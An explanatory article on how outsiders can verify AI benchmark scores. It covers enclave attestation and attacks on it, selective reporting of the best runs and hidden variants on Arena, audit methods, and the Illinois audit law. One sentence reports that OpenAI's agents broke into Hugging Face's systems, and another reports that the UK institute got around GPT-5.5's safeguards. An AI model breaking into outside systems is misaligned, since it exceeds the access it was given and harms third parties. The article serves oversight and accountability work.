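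Newer GPUs support confidential computing, which extends the enclave's protection to the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the overhead to about five times, but did not test it. They also noted in 2025 that the technology didn't support using several GPUs together, which ruled out models too large for one chip. In April 2026, Bicakci cited a Microsoft service that runs language models in hardware-protected virtual machines and a published design from Anthropic. Both are designed to protect customers' prompts or the model, and neither by itself attests a benchmark score.

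### Trusting the chip

A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical assumptions, while an attestation also requires the chip to keep its signing key secret and to isolate the enclave from the rest of the machine. Anyone who extracted the key could sign any result without running a model.

Researchers have broken this isolation in several ways. Schnabl and colleagues cite side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing; active attacks by the machine that hosts the enclave; and memory aliasing, in which two addresses secretly refer to the same memory. These attacks matter more here than in ordinary cloud computing, where customers mainly fear outsiders or a rogue employee of the provider. A developer that audits its own model may own the machine and have a reason to attack it.

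The signed statement includes a hash of the enclave's software, so verifiers can stop accepting versions with known flaws. They would then have to decide how to treat scores that those versions had already signed.

Another precaution is to run the audit separately on chips from different makers and compare the results. A forger would have to break every chip to make false results agree. But this puts the secret model and questions into several enclaves, and an attacker can steal them by breaking any one. In the prototype, Amazon both ran the machines and vouched for the enclaves, so the verifier had to trust Amazon for both.

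### Ten attestations and one publication

Even with perfect hardware, an attestation describes only the run it comes from. Suppose a developer runs the complete 1,000-task benchmark ten times in an enclave, on the same model. The model's answers vary from run to run, so it gets ten different scores:

72.8%, 73.5%, 74.1%, 74.6%, 74.9%, 75.2%, 75.5%, 75.9%, 76.4% and 77.1%.

A developer tests a model in ten runs of 1,000 graded answers each, and the scores average 75.0%. The developer publishes the attestation for a run that scored 77.1% and deletes the other nine. A verifier checks the chip's signature and the hashes of the model, the program and the questions. The published run includes every task and its score is correct, so the verifier finds nothing wrong, even though nine of the ten runs are missing.

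Differences of this size are realistic. The prototype's compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on the three CPU set-ups, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute such small differences to randomness in how the model chooses its words. (How much a developer gains by choosing the best of several runs is a statistical question that comes up again with evaluation results.)

Zero-knowledge proofs have the same gap. South and colleagues describe their evidence as showing that a model *exists* that achieves the score, and one good run is enough to show this. Choosing the best run also takes little extra computation, because the developer can run the model ten times without proofs and then generate the computationally intensive proof only for the best result.

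An enclave can't solve the problem by counting its own runs. In Attestable Audits, each session starts with empty memory and no permanent storage, so that nothing leaks from one user to the next. The tenth enclave therefore has no record of the other nine. A *nonce*, a random number that the verifier sends to show that an attestation is fresh, doesn't help much either, because the developer can give the same nonce to ten enclaves at once.

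Attestable Audits sends each result to a public log. But the message passes through a machine and a network that other people control, and Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block communication. A developer that hosts the enclave could disconnect it from the log, collect the signed statements itself, and submit only the one it prefers.

### A compulsory log of every run

To prevent this, the log has to record each run before the developer can see its score. The enclave could first send the log its public key and the model's hash, and the auditor would release the test questions only to an enclave with a numbered log entry. The enclave would then keep the score encrypted until the log confirms receiving it. An append-only log, whose operator can't delete entries without being detected, would show all ten runs, and the verifier could calculate the average of 75.0%.

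The developer could still switch off the machine halfway through a run, but without knowing the score. The log would then contain an entry with no result, which a cautious verifier could count as 0%, much as election auditors count a missing ballot as a vote against the winner. This rule would make switching off the machine a poor strategy, but it would also penalize an honest developer whose machine lost power.

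The log needs to include each run's score as well as the number of runs. If a verifier knew only that there had been ten runs and that one scored 77.1%, the average could be anywhere from 7.7% to 97.7%.

The log also has to group runs sensibly. Changing one weight slightly gives the model a completely different hash, so a developer could make ten runs of practically the same model look like runs of ten models. Grouping the entries by developer and benchmark would reveal this, unless the developer could register some of the runs under another company's name.

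Runs outside the enclave are harder to control. If the questions are public, the developer can test on its own GPUs as often as it likes, without attestation. It can try a hundred versions of the model, or a hundred random seeds (the numbers that determine a model's random choices), and then make one logged run with whichever did best. The log would be accurate, but it would include only that run. If the auditor chooses the seed after the developer has committed to a model, the developer can no longer pick a favorable seed, but it can still choose the model that did best in its own tests.

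Secret questions make rehearsal much less useful. They also let the auditor count the runs, because every new enclave has a new key and the auditor has to encrypt the questions again for each one. If the developer did ten runs and published only one, the auditor would know.

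## What does an independent auditor's report add?

An auditor who encrypts secret test questions for each new enclave knows how many times the developer ran the test, but the public doesn't unless the auditor reports it. In arrangements like this, the auditor sees some of the records, and the verifier sees only the auditor's signed opinion, called an *assurance report*. How much the opinion is worth depends on which records the auditor saw, who selected them and what the auditor did with them.

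### Tracing forward and backward

Auditors need different tests for invented records and missing ones. The developer that ran 1,000 tasks in 20 batches left out two batches and reported 720 solved out of 900. An auditor could pick 60 of the 900 counted results and ask to see the original log for each. All 60 logs would exist, because the developer invented nothing. Even checking all 900 would not reveal the two missing batches, because tracing backward from the total to the source tests only whether the counted items exist.

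To find the missing batches, the auditor has to trace forward from the source to the total. The source might be a list of 1,000 tasks kept by the software that schedules work on the developer's machines. If the auditor picks 60 of them at random and checks whether each is included in the total, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 99.8%. An auditor of a shop's accounts would similarly start from delivery notes and check that each has a matching sale.

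An auditor who picks whole batches is much less likely to find the gap. Five batches contain 250 tasks, but the chance that they include at least one of the two missing batches is only 45%. Comparing all 20 batch numbers with the total is better, because it takes minutes and can't miss the gap. The PCAOB standard on audit evidence lets auditors examine every item and gives automated tests as one case where this may make sense.

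Forward tracing fails if the developer has also deleted the two batches from the job list. The auditor should therefore extract the list from the scheduling software in person, or get a list from someone other than the developer.

Later events can also reveal an omission. Auditors looking for unrecorded debts often check whether payments a company made after the end of the year were for money it already owed. An exchange's auditor could do the same with withdrawals in the weeks after a proof of liabilities. If Erin agreed to be left out of the proof and then withdrew 100 coins without depositing any in between, the auditor would find that the exchange hadn't counted what it owed her.

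### Asking outsiders directly

A *confirmation* is a written reply that an outside party, such as a bank or a customer, sends directly to the auditor. If the reply passes through the company first, the company can alter or invent it.

Confirmations can also miss unrecorded debts if the auditor contacts only the creditors on a company's list. Suppose an auditor writes to 100 customers on an exchange's list, and all of them agree with their stated balances. The auditor has learned that the exchange recorded these debts correctly, but nothing about customers who aren't on the list. To find unrecorded debts, an auditor can write to a company's regular suppliers, including those the books show are owed nothing, and ask how much the company owes them. The auditor can also ask a bank for every account and loan in the company's name, without listing the ones already known.

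### What the auditor concludes

Accountants issue three main kinds of report on a figure, which are easy to confuse because all three appear on an accounting firm's letterhead.

| Type of work | What the accountant concludes |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the figure is correct in all material respects |
| Limited assurance | Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong |
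| Agreed-upon procedures | No conclusion, only a list of the steps taken and what each one found |

"Material" means large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the figure. An audit of annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Limited assurance requires less work, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that seem unusual. An accountant who does very little testing is less likely to find anything wrong, so the reader needs to know what work the accountant did.

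For an agreed-upon procedures report, the client and the accountant agree on the steps in advance. The accountant could truthfully write that the developer supplied a file of 900 results and that 720 of them were marked as solved. If the agreed steps did not include comparing the file with an independent list of tasks, nobody has tested whether the file is complete, and the reader has to notice that this step is missing.

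### When another company keeps the records

Many companies hire a contractor to keep their records. Suppose a pension fund pays an administrator to record contributions from files that 200 employers send it each month. The administrator can't let every client's auditor search its systems, so it hires one auditor to write a report they can all use. In the United States this is a SOC 1 report, and the international standard for such reports is ISAE 3402. A "type 1" report covers whether the administrator had suitably designed controls on a particular date. A "type 2" report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, usually several months.

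The auditor gives an opinion on the controls, not on the pension fund's total. One control might compare the number of files received with the number processed. This would catch a fault like the one that lost England's Covid-19 files, if the fault happened inside the administrator's systems.

The administrator may use a subcontractor, for instance to convert the files to a common format. The auditor's report on the administrator can exclude the subcontractor's controls, which accountants call the "carve-out" method. The subcontractor could then lose a file before the administrator counts it, even if every control in the report worked. The pension fund would need a separate report on the subcontractor.

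These reports also list controls that the client has to run itself. For example, a pension fund may be responsible under the report for comparing the files its administrator receives with the list of employers. If one of 200 employers' files never arrives, the administrator will process the other 199, and only that comparison will reveal the gap. A fund that doesn't read the list of controls may not notice that a file is missing, even if the auditor's opinion is favourable.

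### Failures of evidence, scope and independence

Auditors often neglect the basic step of testing data that the audited company gave them. The US audit regulator's inspectors examined 309 audits from 2010 in which the auditor also had to give an opinion on the company's internal controls. In 46 of them (15%), the auditor had too little evidence for that opinion, and failure to test computer-generated data and reports was among the six most common problems. The inspectors also found that auditors lacked enough evidence for an opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures cover every kind of missing evidence. They probably overstate the problem, because the inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. But they show that a signed opinion doesn't guarantee that anyone tested the underlying data for completeness.

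Before it collapsed, the German payments company Wirecard said that partner companies processed payments for it in Asia and that a trustee held the proceeds in bank accounts. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of this money probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, without getting confirmation directly from the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed companies and similar clients for two years.

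Wirecard's problem was invented money, so backward tracing was the right test, but EY didn't trace the money as far as the bank. A newer US rule partly addresses this weakness. When a company gives its auditor electronic information from an outside source, the auditor must test either whether the company changed it or the controls meant to prevent such changes. The rule covers financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). It would help less if a trustee forged the document before the company received it.

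The main problem with the exchange reports of 2022 was their scope. After the exchange FTX collapsed that November, Binance hired the accounting firm Mazars to report on its bitcoin holdings. Mazars found that Binance held about 582,000 bitcoin and owed customers about 598,000, so its coverage was 97%. Including bitcoin that Binance had lent to customers against other collateral raised coverage to 101%. But Mazars had performed agreed-upon procedures, so it gave no opinion. Its work covered only bitcoin, at one moment, and left out Binance's other debts and internal controls.

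Many people still took the report as evidence that Binance was sound. About a week after publishing it, Mazars suspended such work for all its cryptocurrency clients, including Crypto.com and KuCoin. It said it was worried about how the public understood the reports, and the suspension doesn't show that any figure was wrong.

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, did not have an independent auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that the auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give both Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. That describes Wirecard poorly, because the company provided only a tiny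 part of the income of its auditor, EY. EY had no financial reason to please Wirecard but still failed to write to the bank to confirm the company's balances.

### What outside assessors of AI developers can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* is a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a research organisation that promotes independent audits of leading AI developers. Most outside assessments of these developers are still voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

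Auditors' access has varied widely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning, but required approval of what METR published, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post. Two months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a way around the safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

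A broader exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered internal AI systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final text, though they could redact their own non-public information. Until they approved the use of that information, they could also withdraw without any announcement, so a reader can't tell whether four companies began the exercise or six did and two withdrew. METR says it offered this option because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

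Assessors can sometimes get missing records by asking for them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The investigators pointed out that their data were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August (METR, 2026). The added transcripts made the report much better, but OpenAI still selected and supplied the data. Redwood Research notes that checking OpenAI's own account of the incident was outside the investigation's scope.

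OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may get versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training and evaluation data, and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. One of them, Transluce, will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Transluce could find a subject that OpenAI never tested, but it would also need a complete list of runs to find tests that OpenAI ran and didn't report.

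### The proposed assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At higher levels, the auditor gets more access, relies less on the company's own statements and can detect more kinds of omission.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor should detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks; queries to the model and a few internal documents | Obvious gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems and training runs; any deliberate concealment |
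| 2 | Months; sample logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Selective reporting of favourable evaluation results | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs |
| 3 | Years; all models, relevant staff and decisions | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion by several parties |
| 4 | Continuous; several audit teams and surprise inspections | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

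They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. That would not be enough in financial auditing, because under the PCAOB standard, questioning a company's staff is not sufficient evidence by itself. Brundage and colleagues accept that this wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields, but argue that it is still better than a company assessing itself.

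Whether a level 2 auditor can detect selective reporting of evaluation results, as the paper claims, depends on how the auditor works. One method the paper lists, a form of backward tracing, is to repeat a sample of the developer's evaluations and check that they were run as described. If the developer ran a benchmark ten times and reported the best score, repeating the benchmark might show that the score was a little lucky, but it wouldn't show that nine other runs existed. To find those runs, the auditor would have to start from the testing logs and look for each run in the report. A level 2 auditor gets only samples of those logs, so it matters a great deal who chooses them.

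Level 3 depends on *compute accounting*, which means checking that a company's declared uses of its chips account for all the work the chips did. This is in effect forward tracing that starts from the chips. Brundage and colleagues also say auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This gives the company an incentive to hand over records, but only those the auditor knows to ask for.

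### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois will be the first US state to require such audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a legal threshold for training computation to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Some of the Act's other rules also apply to smaller developers of such models.

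The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risks and whether the developer's internal controls are adequate. The audit doesn't cover a benchmark score for ordinary coding. But those rules also require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer left the two worst batches out of a test of whether its model could help make a biological weapon, the audit could therefore cover the omission.

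The Act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require them to read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the Act doesn't specify whether they must provide reasonable or limited assurance. Auditors must also describe their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, which should let readers judge whether anyone traced the underlying records forward to the reported results.

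The developer publishes a redacted audit report and sends the same version to the state. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full text. The state, like the public, may therefore have to rely on the auditor's opinion without seeing all the reasoning behind it.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits fees that depend on the result, but its audit provisions don't stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable firm the following year. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares paid AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Fines may do little to offset this pressure, because a first violation of the Act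 costs a large developer at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that has to hire an auditor.

### Employees who know about a missing batch

An employee may know about a batch that no document mentions. Suppose an engineer saw a colleague delete two of 20 batches from both the results and the job list. An auditor comparing those records would find 18 batches in each. If the engineer tells the auditor that there were 20, the auditor can check the records against that count and look for other traces of the missing two, such as backups or a bill for the computing time.

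The Illinois Act forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting violations of the Act or serious dangers from catastrophic risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. New York's comparable law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini explains that employees in California can sue over retaliation, while the Illinois Act creates no private right to sue.

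The Illinois protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who notices an undeclared training run may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The Act protects reports to state and federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to the outside auditor. An employee who wants the Act's protection would therefore have to report the missing batches to one of these recipients, and the auditor might learn of them only if that recipient passed the information on.

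It is hard to know how often anyone would speak up. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list whistleblower programmes among six ways to verify rules on AI development. They consider the programmes simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Dozens of people might have to stay silent to hide a months-long training run on thousands of chips, whereas one person can delete an evaluation result. At the highest of AVERI's proposed levels, auditors would offer rewards to anyone who reveals undeclared computing. This might help if many people know about a violation, but it can't help when a file goes missing by accident and no employee has noticed.

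## How can outsiders check the evaluation results that AI developers report?

A developer can leave results out of a benchmark score by deleting a failed batch. It also decides which answers count, how many times to run the test, which version of the model to enter and which benchmarks to report.

### What can be missing from a score

| Left out | Example | What a verifier needs in order to notice |
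|---|---|---|
| Responses | Answers that the grading program can't read | The number of answers graded |
| Tasks | Tasks that don't run on the developer's machines | The benchmark's full task list |
| Attempts | Four failed tries at a task the model solved on the fifth | The number of tries allowed per task |
| Runs | Nine of ten complete runs | A log of every run |
| Model variants | Versions of the model that scored worse | A list of the versions tested |
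| Whole benchmarks | A test on which the model did badly | A list of benchmarks fixed in advance |

The number of tries a model gets at each task can greatly affect its score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on any one try. If the developer gives it five tries and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is about 97%. This measure, called pass@5, is fine if the developer labels it. Without the label, readers will assume one try per task and think the model solves nearly twice as many tasks on a single try as it does.

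Excluding records does little harm if the developer lists them and gives a reason that doesn't depend on how well the model did. Readers can then check the reason and work out how much the missing records could matter, which they can't do if the developer doesn't disclose the exclusion.

### Two disclosed exclusions

In the Attestable Audits prototype, leaving out about 52 unreadable answers raised a small model's score on 500 general knowledge questions from 51.4% to 57.4%. Schnabl and colleagues reported both figures, and which one is better depends on the reader's purpose. The 51.4% figure suits a company that wants to feed the model's answers into other software that can't use unreadable ones. Someone measuring the model's general knowledge has a reason to leave those answers out, but using 57.4% means assuming that they were correct as often as the rest. If all of them were correct but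 badly formatted, the score would be 61.8%.

Whether unreadable answers are counted also affects comparisons. The uncompressed version scored 58.9%, 7.5 points higher than this compressed model. The gap shrinks to 1.5 points if the compressed model's unreadable answers are left out, but that comparison is fair only if the uncompressed model's unreadable answers are left out too.

In the other case, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gave GPT-5 a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems for models to fix. The score covers only 477 of them. OpenAI said that solutions to the other 23 did not reliably pass on its infrastructure, and it named all 23.

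OpenAI had a reasonable ground for excluding the 23 tasks, since even a correct fix would have failed on those machines. Still, they make up 4.6% of the benchmark, so GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks could be anywhere from 71.5%, if it failed all 23, to 76.1%, if it solved them all. A rival that solved 75% of the full 500 might be ahead of GPT-5 or behind it. The comparison with OpenAI's earlier model o3, which scored 69.1%, is safer because OpenAI left out the same tasks for both.

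A single run on the 477 tasks could not have produced the figure of 74.9%, because solving 357 gives 74.8% and solving 358 gives 75.1%. OpenAI probably averaged several runs, but it didn't say in the announcement how many.

Because the benchmark is public, others can check whether the excluded tasks are unusual, provided they know which tasks those are. The research group Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the effect on one set of published results for GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, would have been 0.1 points (59.8% instead of 59.9%). At least one model had already solved 11 of the 16 tasks, so most were not impossibly hard.

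### What became of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had examined 138 tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the tests reject correct solutions. One test required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

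OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions, so the models must have been trained on them. One of the first signs of this was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

If about 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, a score on all 500 isn't necessarily a good measure, and a developer could have sound reasons to exclude more than 23. But OpenAI looked for faults in tasks that its model often failed, so it would mostly have found faults that lower scores. Tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions are more likely to be among those the model solves. Removing only the faulty tasks that models fail would therefore raise every model's score by more than it should.

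OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. This audit did look for lax tests, and human reviewers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 public tasks. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

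Epoch AI still publishes results for SWE-bench Verified, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### How much the best run gains

Choosing among runs is harder to notice than choosing among tasks, because the published run can be complete. Its effect depends on how much scores vary by chance. If a model's true rate is $p$ and the benchmark has $n$ tasks, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true rate, is

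$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{500}} \approx 1.9\text{ percentage points}$$

for a model with a true rate of 75% on 500 tasks. The highest of ten independent scores lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. A developer that runs ten such tests and publishes the best one can therefore expect to report about 78%.

| Independent tries | Expected gain from publishing the best |
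|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points |
| 27 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tries. Ten times as many runs, 100 instead of ten, add less than two points.

These figures would hold if each run used a fresh set of 500 tasks. Repeated runs on the same tasks vary less, because some tasks are so easy or so hard for a model that the result never changes. If a model always solves 350 of the 500, never solves 100, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 50, its true rate is still 75%, but the standard deviation between runs is only 0.7 points, and the best of ten runs averages about 1.1 points above the true rate.

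Real coding agents seem to fall between these two cases. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models with two sets of supporting software. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs would score about 2.3 points above the average run.

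Averaging more runs reduces the effect of chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarises these experiments, reports that detecting a real improvement of two points takes about nine runs. Detecting one point takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. A two-point improvement from one run is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement, even if the developer hid nothing.

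### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Developers usually have several candidate versions of a model before a release. They can test them all and publish only the highest score. This differs slightly from choosing the best run, because the top-scoring version may really be better than the others, but its score will also contain some luck.

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, scaled so that an AI model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival.

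*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Arena let developers test anonymous variants of their models and keep the results private. It identified 27 variants that Meta tested from January to March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and ten that Google tested. Meta's total was 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for images was included. The paper identified none from academic laboratories.

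To estimate how much a developer could gain, the paper simulates variants with an average score of 1,200. It reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

The researchers also entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, an AI company that employs several of them and competes on the leaderboard. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between those.

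Arena disputed much of this. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It also pointed out that the simulated gains depended on how much the variants differed, a value Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It said the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped.

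Arena is right that the gap was noise, but a developer can exploit noise by publishing the best of many scores. Each copy's margin of error was about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. This is well below the simulated gains but twice Arena's estimate, mainly because a margin that wide implies fewer than 3,000 votes.

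Arena's better argument is that a score's gain from luck shrinks over time, because voting continues after a model's release and the new votes played no part in choosing the variant. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had another 2,000 votes. This works well for the released model, though not immediately. If Arena pools 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about half of the gain from luck remains.

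New votes don't show how the other 26 variants did. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first reply didn't address this. Hiding the losing variants encourages developers to game the leaderboard and denies the public useful evidence of how good a developer's models usually are.

The released model may also differ from the one that was tested. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that its high-scoring Llama 4 entry had been customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the publicly available version for testing and released more than 2,000 individual comparisons (Willison, 2025). *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. In that case, every reported score could be correct even though no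 single model achieved them all.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants each developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Developers can still test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during the test. Arena marks the scores of models released after such a test as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

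### How many hidden variants can a lead withstand?

Readers who suspect hidden variants usually can't correct the published score for them, because they don't know how many there were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden variants there could have been before a published lead stops being good evidence that the developer is ahead.

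Suppose a developer tests $k$ variants, publishes the best score, and compares it with the score of one rival model. Express all scores in units of their standard error. The published lead is

$$M = \max(S_1, \dots, S_k) - S_q,$$

where $S_1$ to $S_k$ are the variants' scores and $S_q$ is the rival's. Yang and Chen assume the case most favourable to a lucky lead in which the developer has no real advantage, namely that every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The probability $P$ of a lead greater than $m$ is then

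$$P = 1 - \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(g)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-g}{s}\right)^{k} dg, \qquad s^2 = 1 - \rho_w.$$

Here $g$ is the luck that all the variants share. For instance, an unluckily low score for the rival increases every variant's lead. This shared luck is normally distributed with density $f$, mean zero and variance $1 + \rho_w - 2\rho_b$, where $\rho_w$ is the correlation between two variants' scores and $\rho_b$ is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. Given $g$, the rest of each variant's luck is independent of the others', with standard deviation $s$. The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, gives the probability that one variant's lead stays below $m$, and raising it to the power $k$ gives the probability that all $k$ leads do. The integral averages this over the possible values of $g$. Subtracting that average from one gives the chance that at least one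 variant's lead exceeds $m$.

They want the largest $k$ for which this probability is at most 5%. For example, suppose a developer reports 80% on 500 tasks and its rival has 75%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores. The standard error of the gap is about 1.9 points, so the lead is about 2.7 standard errors. One variant with no real advantage would show a lead this large about 0.37% of the time. The chance that at least one of 13 such variants would do so is at most 13 times as high, or 4.8%, while for 14 that limit is above 5%. The five-point lead therefore meets the 5% standard with up to 13 hidden variants, whatever the correlation between them. A three-point lead, 78% against 75%, doesn't meet it even with a single variant.

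A developer may need to test more variants to get a lucky score when the variants get the same questions right and wrong, because each extra variant then adds little chance of one. Testing 27 perfectly correlated variants is no better than testing one. In the scenarios Yang and Chen tried, 27 correlated variants gave as much chance of a lucky score as five to 19 independent ones.

The correlation between variants is hard to determine. For five versions of one small model, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores, which is how the leaderboard they studied ranks models. One benchmark had 14,042 questions and the other 1,319. The larger one dominates the pool, but the smaller one causes 91% of the chance variation in the average because a score on fewer questions is noisier. When they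 treated the larger benchmark's 57 subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the units of random variation, the correlation for the average rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

One analysis examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model beats the next-ranked model from a different developer. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence, even if the developer had hidden no model variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Chance alone could therefore explain nearly all the differences between neighbouring models, which makes hidden variants a secondary problem on crowded leaderboards.

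The claim for first place was one of the three exceptions, with a lead of 2.61 standard errors. It holds with up to 11 hidden variants, however they are correlated, and with up to 13 to 17 at the correlations that Yang and Chen use as examples. It would hold with 27, the number that Meta tested on Arena, only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the other estimates.

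None of this estimates how many variants the developer tested. A lead of 2.61 standard errors might come from one excellent model or from the luckiest of 30 ordinary ones, and the published score would be the same either way. Outsiders also can't estimate the correlation without the scores the developer hid. The public knows about Meta's 27 variants only because Singh and colleagues watched Arena while the tests were running.

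The method also assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores. The guarantee does not cover a developer that looks at its results, adjusts the model and tries again. Passing the test shows only that at least one of the developer's variants is better than the rival, and that variant may not be the one the developer released.

### Registering an evaluation before it starts

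A developer could remove much of the doubt about its results by registering the model, the tasks, the number of runs and the rule for excluding answers before testing begins, as drug companies do with trials. But a developer can run the test privately before registering it, so registration is much stronger when someone else controls the questions and when the test starts.

Arena has a rule of this kind for models that are already public. Once it starts testing one, it won't pause or end the test and will publish the score. Extending the rule to unreleased variants would reveal all of a developer's entries, as Singh and colleagues proposed.

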